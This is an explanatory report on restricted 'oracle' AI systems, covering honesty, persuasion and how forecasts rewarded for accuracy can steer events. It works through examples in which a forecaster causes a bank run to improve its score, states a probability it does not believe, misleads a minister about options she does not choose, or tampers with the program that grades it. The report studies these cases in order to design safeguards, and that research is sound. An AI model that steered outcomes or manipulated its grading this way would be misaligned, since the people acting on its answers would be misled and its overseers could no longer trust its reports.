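# Honesty in capability-restricted AI systems, and the influence they can have through communication alone

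## What a restricted AI system is, and what honesty means for it

A capability-restricted AI system is one whose makers have deliberately limited it, for example by denying it tools, goals, certain knowledge or long answers, but that still communicates with people. Suppose a government installs one in a minister's office. The computer has no internet connection, and the system has no tools for sending messages or running programs and keeps no memory between conversations. The minister types a question and reads the answer. She asks whether a dam is safe, how a rise in fuel duty would affect small hauliers, or how likely an earthquake is this month.

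The arrangement is attractive because nothing happens outside the office unless she acts on an answer. Its value depends on how well the system's makers can guarantee its honesty through rewards, training or testing, and on how far answers alone, even true ones, can change what she believes and does.

The idea is older than the chatbots that now make it concrete. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate took place, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle" for an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. Yudkowsky (2008) criticized the idea in *Dreams of friendliness*, arguing that even a machine that only answers questions needs a powerful search process to find the right answers. According to a comment under that post, Bostrom still thought the concept might be important. The fullest early treatment was *Thinking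 Inside the Box* by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012). They studied oracles because giving a superintelligent system motives that are safe for people had proved harder than expected, and a narrower design looked more tractable. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

### Four kinds of restriction

The minister's system is an oracle, so it is mainly restricted in the actions it can take. It has no browser, no email and no way to move money. Restricting its actions doesn't reduce its ability to persuade, because persuasion needs only words. Persuasion here means influencing people through reasons and evidence that they can inspect and reject. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language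 models. Their attitudes moved by an average of around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the models could influence them only through conversation.

Removing a system's memory limits its influence a little more. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that prolonged interaction lets influence build up in small and sometimes unnoticed steps. A system that starts each day with no record of past conversations cannot use one to plan this. But influence can still build up, because the minister remembers yesterday's conversation.

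A designer can also restrict a system's goals, and try to build one with no aims of its own. One example is a pure predictor, which takes a body of data and returns probabilities for what the next data will be. The Scientist AI proposal describes such a predictor, with no stake in outcomes. LessWrong distinguishes these designs from oracles that do have a goal, which is to supply the information people ask for and nothing else. Researchers dispute whether a goal-free "tool" would stay goal-free as it grew more capable. Even if it did, it could write a stirring speech for the minister whenever she wanted one. The restriction removes any reason of the system's own to persuade her, but not its skill at persuasion.

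Restricting what a model knows usually begins with its training text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. A classifier marked the medical words and word fragments in a large body of educational web text. During training, the model either learned nothing from predicting them or was given a blank marker instead. The largest models scored around chance on two medical examinations, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The blank marker was the more thorough method, and an unfiltered model could have matched the resulting performance on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered more coarsely, removing whole documents related to biological threats.

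Such ignorance has to withstand further training, because anyone who has a published model's weights can train it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training steps that worsen the model's grasp of medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one that had only been filtered. Both experiments used small models of at most 1 to 2 billion parameters, and neither tested a dangerous subject.

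A developer probably could not filter out persuasion in the same way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, and examples of persuasion appear in all kinds of text, including sermons, adverts, court judgments and letters to landlords. A model trained without medical material would know fewer medical facts, so it would presumably be less persuasive on medical questions, but it would be as persuasive as before on unrelated subjects such as fuel duty.

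Persuasion also doesn't seem to depend on a single skill that a developer could find and remove. An obvious candidate is the ability to work out what another person knows and wants, and to plan around it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested this with a game in which a persuader must get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its choice only when the revealed facts served its assigned values. OpenAI's model o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out those values by asking, while human persuaders did moderately well. When people replaced the program as targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders. The researchers attribute this to rhetoric, which people respond to and the program did not.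 The experiments didn't test removing the planning skill, since o3 lacked it to begin with, and o3's lead over humans was statistically significant only when persuaders could see information about the target's views in advance.

The last restriction is on the channel, the route by which a system's output reaches people, and it can limit length, speed and content. The minister's staff might set up the system so that it can return only a number from 0 to 100, or one option from a list she has written. This does make the system less persuasive, because a bare number contains no reasons. The number can still influence her, though, because she will act on it if she trusts it, and it gives her less to check than a page of argument would. Milder limits reduce persuasion less. In the study that Simon describes, conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single static messages, depending on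 the model, so a single message still had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

### Honesty and its relatives

Honesty means saying what one believes, without trying to create a false belief. Truthfulness means saying only what is true, whatever one believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, express the core of the difference in three conditions, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

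- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. An honest system with false beliefs can still tell people many falsehoods. A system that never speaks satisfies the first two conditions trivially. This matters for restricted systems in particular, because limiting what a system can say makes it easier to call the system honest but makes that honesty less useful to the person asking.

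Suppose the minister's system learned from documents that end in March. Engineers find a crack in the dam in June, and in September the minister asks the system about the dam. It answers that the dam has no known defects. This is an honest error, and restricting a system's knowledge makes such errors more likely.

Training can also lead a system to believe a falsehood. If it rewards the system for stating the falsehood and penalises it for stating what it does not believe, the system can satisfy both demands by believing the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion", and it is one of their reasons for setting standards on truthfulness instead of honesty alone. Since no system can be right about everything, they propose that a system should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have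 recognised this.

Suppose now that the system has the engineers' report and answers that no dam of this design has ever failed. This is true, but there are only two such dams, and the other one opened last spring. If the system chose that sentence to reassure her, it was truthful but dishonest. It would still meet the condition for honesty in the list above, because it believes what it stated. Evans and colleagues deal with this case under a wider ideal, "broad truthfulness", which also covers calibration and clarity. Anthropic, in its published guidance for its Claude models, rules it out under non-deception, which forbids creating false impressions even through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". The two documents use "truthful" differently, because Anthropic uses it to mean asserting only what one believes, which Evans and colleagues call honest.

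A system's forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Calibration describes a whole record of forecasts, and a dishonest system can achieve it. If it rains on 30% of days, a system that forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, even if it could predict which days would be wet and withheld that information.

A calibrated forecast can also do harm. Suppose the system puts the chance of a severe earthquake near the capital this month at 2%, and its past forecasts of 2% have come true 2% of the time. The minister publishes the figure, and half the city panics and tries to leave. The panic doesn't affect the chance of an earthquake, so the forecast is as good as it was before. If she had asked about the failure of a bank instead, the panic would have changed the odds. A forecast is self-affecting if publishing it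 changes the chance of what it predicts. The literature calls this phenomenon performative prediction.

Non-manipulation concerns the means a system uses to change someone's mind. Anthropic's definition allows evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but not techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. A system can avoid manipulation and still be wrong, if it argues soberly from the documents that end in March. It can also manipulate someone while saying only things that are true and that it believes. Suppose the minister mentions early in a conversation that her brother drowned in a flood, and the system then opens every answer about the dam's budget with an accurate description of a drowning.

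These definitions use the word "belief", whose meaning is not obvious for a machine. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A model then lies when it makes a statement that contradicts this belief in order to get someone to accept the statement. This definition makes honesty measurable, but a model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would count as mistaken rather than dishonest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Any guarantee of honesty therefore requires some way of finding out what the system believes, whereas a guarantee of truthfulness requires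 someone who can check the facts. The minister may be consulting the system because nobody in her office can check them.

### Influence, and the difference between ability and tendency

Influence is any change in a person's beliefs or actions that a system's output causes, intended or not. Persuasion, as defined above, works through the person's own judgement, while manipulation bypasses it by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" as the umbrella term and call its reason-giving form "rational persuasion". Simon uses "persuasion" only for reason-giving, as this report does.

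The distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. They add that good reasons do not guarantee good results. Someone might use excellent evidence to persuade a carer to give a child a nutritious meal, when neither knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

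Steering is influence that moves people or events towards a particular outcome, by whatever means. It can work entirely through good reasons. If the minister's system reliably produces three strong arguments for the cheaper of two projects and one for the more expensive, the ministry will drift towards cheap projects without having read a false sentence. Nobody has to intend this for it to happen, as long as some process, in training or afterwards, favoured answers with that effect.

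A system's ability to influence people is distinct from its tendency to try. Most restrictions limit the ability, while honesty training and attempts to build a system without goals target the tendency. Measurements of the two don't always match, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants faced a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read one-sided information cards. Others talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push one side. In roughly half of these conversations, the model was also told to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the rest, it could choose its technique but was told not to deceive.

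On public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative cues when the instructions asked for them, and 8.8% when they did not. Both versions of the model shifted participants' beliefs more than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant, even though one produced manipulative responses more than three times as often. On investments and supplements, however, the manipulative instructions produced larger shifts on some measures, though the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. Even the 8.8% comes from a model told to argue for one side, so it is not an estimate of how often an uninstructed system would manipulate. The policy result suggests that an inspector could read the minister's transcripts, find hardly any manipulation, and still not know how much the system had changed her beliefs.

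## Rewarding accurate answers, and why forecasts can still steer events

A designer who wants honest forecasts from a restricted system can try rewarding it for accuracy. The system gives a probability, and once the outcome is known, it receives a larger reward the closer its forecast was. But some measures of closeness encourage dishonest forecasts. Suppose the system estimates a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and its penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. An honest forecast of 0.3 has a penalty of 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't, an average of 0.42. A forecast of 0 has a penalty of 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, an average of 0.30. The system therefore does better by forecasting that rain is impossible than by reporting its own estimate.

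### Why squaring the error makes honesty pay

A proper scoring rule is a reward for forecasts that is highest on average when the forecaster reports its true belief. Squaring the distance is enough to produce one. Let q be the chance of the event and p the reported chance. The loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

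The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the expected loss is lowest at p = q. In the rain example, the expected loss is now 0.21 for the honest forecast, 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for a forecast of 0%.

This is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and meteorologists' early work on rewarding truthful forecasts. A logarithmic score is also proper, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers use the same quantity to train language models to predict text. Some developers now apply proper scores to forecasts of real events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B make forecasts from information that predated the outcomes, and rewarded it once the events had resolved. Its Brier score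 improved by 27%, its calibration error halved, and it outperformed a related model seven times its size.

The guarantee covers honesty, not truthfulness. In the formula, q is what the system believes, because the system calculates its expected loss from its own beliefs. It therefore minimizes that loss by reporting what it believes, even if that belief is mistaken.

The guarantee also assumes that the forecaster cares only about its average score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that most real contests break this assumption by ranking entrants and giving prizes only to the best. According to *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026), when there are many entrants and few events, we should expect entrants to report 0% or 100% for every event and hope to be lucky. Another assumption is that training preserves the incentive. *AlphaBet* (2026), which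 trains forecasting agents on proper scores, warns that it may not, and cites a finding that a normalisation step in one popular training method can make models overconfident about yes-or-no events.

The most important assumption here is that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recalls that the computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. It holds for rain but often fails for events that people bring about, because people can act on the forecasts they read. For example, Moore's Law began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips and became a target for the industry. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

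### When the forecast changes the event

Let f(p) be the chance of the event once people have heard the forecast p. A forecast is self-consistent if p = f(p), meaning it is still right after it is published. Such a p is a fixed point of f. The number of fixed points depends on how people react to the forecast.

If the chance of an event changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will be accurate. On a square graph of the chance against the forecast, a continuous curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. If the chance also always moves by less than the forecast does, exactly one forecast is accurate. If it moves by more, there can be several, and if it jumps, there may be none. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example in which every possible forecast is wrong. If the forecast chance of a surge in Covid cases is above 50%, the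 government imposes social distancing and the surge doesn't come. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and cases surge.

Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, since a public forecast can change events in a way that makes it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a public forecast can influence events and still be right.

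Having several fixed points is a bigger problem for safety than having none. Suppose the minister from the previous section publishes her system's forecast of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 50%, most depositors leave their money alone, and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is above 50%, enough of them rush to withdraw that the chance is 99%. Both 10% and 99% are self-consistent. With f(p) in place of q, the expected loss becomes

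(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

At either fixed point the left-hand term is zero, so only the right-hand term counts. That term is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a forecast of 10%, and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, about one-ninth as much, for a forecast of 99%. A system rewarded for accuracy therefore does better by forecasting 99% and so causing the run.

Neither forecast is false or misstates what the system believes. Across a hundred such banks, about 10 runs would follow the low forecast and about 99 would follow the high one, so both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. An auditor who checked only the forecasts' accuracy would prefer the system that gave the high forecast, even though it had caused about 89 more runs.

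The score rewards a predictable outcome, whether or not that outcome is a bank run and regardless of which outcome people would prefer. The system would do better by calming the depositors if a reassuring forecast cut the chance of a run below 1%. At 0.5%, for example, the expected loss would be about 0.005.

### What the formal results establish

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) generalized the problem in *Performative Prediction*. They distinguish two standards for a model that changes the world it predicts. A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the world it brings about, so that retraining it on fresh data would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged in the world it would bring about. In the bank example, both forecasts are stable, but only the 99% forecast is optimal.

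They also showed that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is suitably curved and the world reacts weakly enough. For a single forecast scored by squared error, "weakly enough" means that moving the forecast by one percentage point moves the event's chance by less than one point. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. Without these conditions, retraining can make the model swing back and forth forever, as it would in the Covid example. The depositors' sudden reaction also breaks the conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply to the bank example.

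Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether the forecaster would be honest, counting a forecast as honest if it was self-consistent. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only the true belief gets the best score), there are situations where exactly one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts to the forecast, this almost always happens.

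For example, suppose the chance of a strike is 22.5% plus a quarter of whatever chance the system announces. The only self-consistent forecast is 30%, with an expected loss of 0.21. If the system announces 20% instead, the chance of a strike falls to 27.5%. Being wrong by 7.5 points adds 0.0056 to the expected loss, but the outcome is easier to predict because a strike is less likely, so the total falls to 0.205. The system therefore gains by announcing a forecast it doesn't believe. Unlike the accurate forecaster in the bank example, which steers events with an honest statement, this system does so by being slightly dishonest.

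With the quadratic score and a yes-or-no event, the gap between the announced and the resulting chance can't exceed the strength of the reaction times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the strike example, that limit is 0.25 × 0.30, or exactly the 7.5 points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 randomly generated worlds with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the optimal forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. These were toy worlds with simple linear reactions, so the figure gives only a rough idea of what to expect elsewhere.

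A better scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that push the optimal forecast as close to self-consistency as the designer likes. But they proved that under every such rule, the stakes vary enormously with the probability. A human expert might earn millions for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even the rules that work for yes-or-no events reward some fixed points more than others, which caused the problem in the bank example.

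Calibration tests don't help either. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react to them, if it can choose them partly at random. In the Covid example, it could switch at random between 49% and 51%. Cases would surge about half the time, so the average forecast would match the average outcome, though each forecast would lean the wrong way. Perdomo showed that forecasts can pass very demanding calibration tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Someone looking only at the data might conclude that the forecaster had no influence and was very good at forecasting.

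### Would a real system do this?

All these results concern a forecaster that accounts for its own influence when it maximises its score. A language model trained on old data has had no chance to do this, because the events it forecast had already happened. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, accept that such training gives the model no incentive to consider its influence. But the training gives it no incentive to ignore that influence either, because the data include no case where a forecast could have affected the outcome and the correct answer ignored that effect. What the model does once people read its forecasts depends on how it generalises.

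Other routes don't depend on generalisation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several, including a model that searches through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score, and competition between models. The competitive route requires no intention. Suppose two firms sell forecasts of bank runs, one habitually gloomy and one habitually calm. The gloomy firm will have the better record, so customers will switch to it.

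Hubinger and colleagues worry most about where this leads with very capable predictors. Stable worlds are the easiest to predict, and the researchers remark that living humans are harder to predict than dead ones. They argue that people refusing to act on forecasts of catastrophe wouldn't solve this, because it would favour predictable futures that merely look good to the people reading about them, and people are poor judges of complicated futures. Sometimes refusing is also against each person's own interest. A shareholder who hears that a price will fall is better off selling, and a depositor who hears that a bank will fail is better off withdrawing, although everyone would be better off if nobody did.

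The argument is speculative, and Hubinger and colleagues don't assume that predictors will generally try to maximise their accuracy. But the bank example needs only an audience that reacts and some process that favours good scores, which is much less than a superhuman predictor.

### Removing the reward for steering

The formula for the expected loss suggests a remedy. The incentive to steer comes from the term f(p)(1 − f(p)), so a designer could try to remove it and penalise only the gap between the forecast and the resulting chance. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate that gap when the same situation occurs many times. If a forecast p accompanies n similar cases and the event happens in a fraction r of them, the penalty is

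(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

On average this equals (p − f(p))², which is zero for both bank forecasts, so the system has no incentive to choose 99% over 10%, or 10% over 99%. The method also needs at least two comparable cases, which a one-off event doesn't offer. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to a simple model of yes-or-no forecasts, which makes it possible to construct scores that discourage manipulation.

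Another approach is for the minister to ask what would happen under each action open to her, rather than what will happen. If the forecast affects the outcome only through her choice of action, the answers no longer depend on the forecast. But the system can now influence her choice. Hudson uses an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm (2010), as do Boeken and colleagues. Suppose project A has a 50% chance of finishing on time and project B has a 25% chance, and she will pick the one with the better forecast. If the system is honest, she picks A, and the system's expected loss is 0.25. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, she picks B, and its expected loss falls to about 0.19. Its forecast for B is accurate, and nobody tests the lie about A because she didn't choose A. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids this kind of problem in general.

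Rewarding the system according to how well her decision turns out would align its incentives with her interests. But someone would then have to specify what counts as a good outcome, and Hubinger and colleagues observe that a system rewarded for bringing about chosen outcomes is essentially an agent, which the restriction was meant to avoid.

Hudson's solution is to have two or more systems compete, scoring each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If the true chance is q and two systems report p₁ and p₂, the difference between their expected losses is (p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)², because q(1 − q) appears in both and cancels. Steering the minister to a project that is easier to predict therefore gives neither system an advantage. Suppose one system gives A 20% while the other honestly gives it 50%, and she goes by the more favourable forecast for each project. She picks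 A, and the dishonest system's expected loss is 0.09 higher than the honest one's.

Hudson proves that under this arrangement she gets the best action and an honest forecast for it, and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition became more accurate about whichever action the simulated user chose but much less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's results soon stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and the user's results kept rising. Competitive training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

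The proof assumes that all the systems know the same things, and nobody has shown that the method works on real forecasts. It also depends on asking about actions. If two competing systems were asked only whether the bank will fail and gave the same answer, both would score zero, whether that answer was 99% or 10%. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) extends the approach to forecasters that also choose which distinctions between outcomes are worth reporting. It proves that no scoring rule can reliably get a single forecaster to make this choice correctly, and uses a second forecaster to keep the first honest.

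Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is why people ask for them, and objects only to letting the system choose among fixed points. The system should instead report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. The interval version starts with the probability of the event if the system gives no answer. It then works out what the probability would be if people reacted to that number as a forecast, and repeats this step with the result until no new values appear. The answer is the range covered. If the chance of a bank run would be 10% without a forecast, the answer is 10%. If nervous depositors already made it 60%, the answer would run from 60% to 99%. Another version includes every self-consistent forecast and would report 10% to 99% in both cases, which is even-handed but gives the minister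 little guidance.

Heitzig's answer always exists, even when no single number is self-consistent, and it reduces to an ordinary forecast when publishing the answer doesn't affect the outcome. Its weakness is that someone has to estimate how people would react to forecasts that are never published, and only the published forecast can be checked against an outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) leaves the choice among fixed points to explicit, audited criteria outside the predictor.

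### Questions whose answers don't depend on being told

None of this is necessary when f is flat, meaning that the chance of the event is the same whatever the system announces. The quadratic score then works as it does for rain. This is true of earthquakes, mathematical facts and anything that has already happened. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking predictors only about the past for this reason, though they add that the model's predictions must reflect the fact that it isn't in the past itself. Some Covid forecasters came close to the same safety by predicting only a short way ahead, before any change in policy could have much effect. For other questions, a designer can try to make the answer independent of its readers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes doing this by training an oracle only on cases in which nobody sees its answer.

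Questions about what would happen under a given condition are safe only if the condition covers every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome. "How likely is a run if the government guarantees all deposits?" is unsafe because depositors who hear a high figure may doubt the guarantee. Small changes of wording can also make a question unsafe. The minister can safely ask how likely an earthquake is this month, but not how many people it would injure, because the answer may affect how many leave the city. She can also safely ask whether the dam has a crack today, but a forecast of whether it will fail within ten years may affect whether she repairs it, and so whether it fails.

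## Oracles that answer as if unread, or in only a few bits

The answers to some of the minister's most important questions, such as whether the bank or the dam will fail, could change the outcome. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two oracle designs that could handle such questions. A counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. People read all of a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, but it has to choose each one from a short list.

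Both designs start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is extremely capable and gives whichever answer earns it the most reward, and at least one possible answer would earn the maximum reward through its effect on the reader. If people read its answers and it can write anything, it will give that answer to any question. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't argue that real oracles will be like this, but they point out that nobody knows how capable such systems will become or how easily answers can manipulate people, and that a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

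A simple way to remove an oracle's incentive to influence its reader is to switch it off, without any reward, before anyone reads its answer. Its reward then can't depend on what the reader does or on whether the answer is accurate, so it has no incentive to give a useful answer. The counterfactual oracle design keeps most of this arrangement and adds an occasional reward for accuracy.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

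Suppose the minister asks how likely a run on the bank is. The oracle writes its answer to a sealed file, and a random draw that it can't predict decides what happens next. Usually the computer ends the session with a reward of zero, shuts the oracle down, and only then shows her the answer. But, say, one time in a hundred, there is an "erasure event" and she never sees the answer. An automated system waits to see whether a run happens, compares the outcome with the file, and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

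Let F be the quantity she asks about, o the oracle's answer, and E the erasure event. I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule. The reward is

R = I_E S(F, o).

The oracle's expected reward is therefore the chance of E multiplied by its expected score when E happens. Its answer can't affect the chance of E, so it can only try to improve the score. Let m be the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer, and v the variance of F in the same circumstances. If the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty when E happens is

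(o − m)² + v.

Nobody reads o in these cases, so it can't change m or v, and the best answer is o = m. In the previous section, by contrast, a forecaster could shrink the term corresponding to v by making events more predictable.

In the bank example, a forecast of 99% had the best expected score because depositors would read it and panic. The counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when depositors can't read its forecast, so the forecast can't affect the chance of a run in those cases. If that chance is 10%, the expected penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% and about 0.88 for a forecast of 99%.

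Answering as if unread removes the oracle's incentive to steer, but not its influence. If depositors were already nervous enough to create a 60% chance of a bank run, the oracle would answer 60%, and publishing that figure would raise the chance to 99%, even though the oracle would gain nothing from the run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the difference between read and unread answers with a small experiment. A simple neural network learned to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies made baseline profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling because investors and customers reacted to them. A company's profit was then 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a baseline of 6, a forecast of 6 led to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A published forecast p would come true only if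 p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives 10.5.

The network learned only from erasure events, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its published forecasts were still wrong. For example, it forecast 6 for a company that then made 7.8. A network that has learned the baselines perfectly will publish forecasts that are too low by 30% of the baseline, a shortfall of 7.5 for the most profitable company. The experiment shows what this kind of training teaches, but its network was too simple to test whether a capable system would find some other way to gain reward.

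The forecast of 6 is an honest answer to the question of what the company would earn if nobody read the forecast. An investor who takes it as a forecast of actual profit will be misled, so anyone who publishes it needs to state the condition too.

Heitzig objects to the condition that nobody reads the answer. Once the minister has read it, the condition is false, and if her beliefs affect the outcome, the answer "describes the wrong world". This is a fair criticism of the company forecasts. But when she wants a warning, she often needs to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that keep themselves from coming true. Suppose the oracle gives the dam a 40% chance of failing within ten years, so the minister has it repaired and it stands. The oracle has told her how likely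 the dam was to fail without the warning. As in the Covid example, there may be no self-consistent forecast to give her instead.

### Checking answers and keeping them unread

The automated system can only grade answers to precise questions with checkable outcomes. The minister could ask for a company's share price in three months, but not which of two taxes is fairer. The quality of the answers she reads also depends on how well the system grades the unread ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if, whenever an erasure happens, someone tries the treatment and the system records the result.

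Within those limits, the design allows long answers and many questions. One erasure event can cover several questions, and the oracle's reward is then the sum of its scores. If no erasure occurs, she can start another oracle as soon as the first has shut down.

But training is slow. Rubi and Johannes note in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that it is also expensive and gives up opportunities to learn. If one answer in a hundred were erased, 10,000 questions would provide only 100 training examples. The minister would also go without an answer 100 times, and she would be tempted to ask again.

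Repeating a question after an erasure would undermine the design. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if the first oracle can anticipate a second one, its best answer will take into account how people react to the second oracle's answer, so they rule out such repeats. Rubi and Johannes expect that people would ask again anyway, perhaps in different words.

The same problem arises if two organisations have counterfactual oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind both asking about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own answer, but expects people to read the other's. In the company experiment, suppose oracles A and B both forecast the profit of the company with a baseline of 6, and investors react to whichever forecast they see. When A's forecast is erased, investors still see B's forecast, b, so A's best answer is 4.2 + 0.6b. Likewise, B's best answer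 is 4.2 + 0.6a, where a is A's forecast. Both hold only if a and b are 10.5, the self-consistent forecast. In the bank example, the two oracles could settle on either 10% or 99%. Neither could gain by changing its answer alone, but the design no longer rules out the worse outcome. Hiding both answers at the same time would solve this, though competing firms would have to coordinate their erasures.

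Rubi and Johannes also consider asking the oracle what would happen in a world where nobody could build one. That would prevent this kind of interaction, but they don't know how to train a system to answer such questions, because there are no real cases to learn from. Such a world would also be so different from ours that the answers would be less useful. They also suggest having the oracle predict what would happen if people received a simpler predictor's output instead of the oracle's.

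Other researchers have tried to avoid hiding real answers. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, so people can read every answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) puts the condition in the question, so the minister would ask how likely a run is, assuming the system's output is deleted immediately. This is much easier than erasing real answers, but without real erasures, nobody can check the answer against a case in which the assumption was true. The paper acknowledges that if the assumption contradicts what the system has learned, any probability could appear valid. It suggests using a second copy of the system to assess whether showing people the answer could cause harm, without letting that copy change the answer.

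### Whether the system would pursue the reward it is given

The mathematics also assumes that the oracle can't influence its grading and that it really pursues the specified reward. Both assumptions came up in the discussion of Wei Dai's 2019 post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The post describes the design in ordinary machine-learning terms, as a system that keeps learning from a random sample of the questions it has just answered. The post quotes an argument for this approach by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If the system can't predict which answers will be in the sample, it can't treat them differently from the ones people will read, so good behaviour on the sample should carry over to the rest.

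Wei Dai initially thought the grading would be secure if a program only measured the distance between the oracle's answer and the outcome. Alex Turner objected that the program is a physical system and that its result isn't causally independent of the oracle's predictions. Christiano replied that the usual training method wouldn't optimise for tampering with the grading, so the real issue was what kind of system training would produce.

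In response, Wei Dai distinguished a system that minimises its true error from one that minimises the error the program records. The two behave identically as long as the program records the error correctly, so training based only on behaviour can't tell them apart. Even a system that minimises its true error could do so by changing the outcome to match its answer. Designers would need a system that minimises its error as if it couldn't influence the outcome. Wei Dai called this a "rather unnatural kind of agent" and wasn't sure how to train one.

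The post also rejects Armstrong and O'Rourke's conclusion that their designs are "both safe and useful". Among other problems, an oracle might predict that a hostile government will one day control its grading and start giving answers that suit that government. It might also behave badly while adjusting to circumstances unlike those it learned from.

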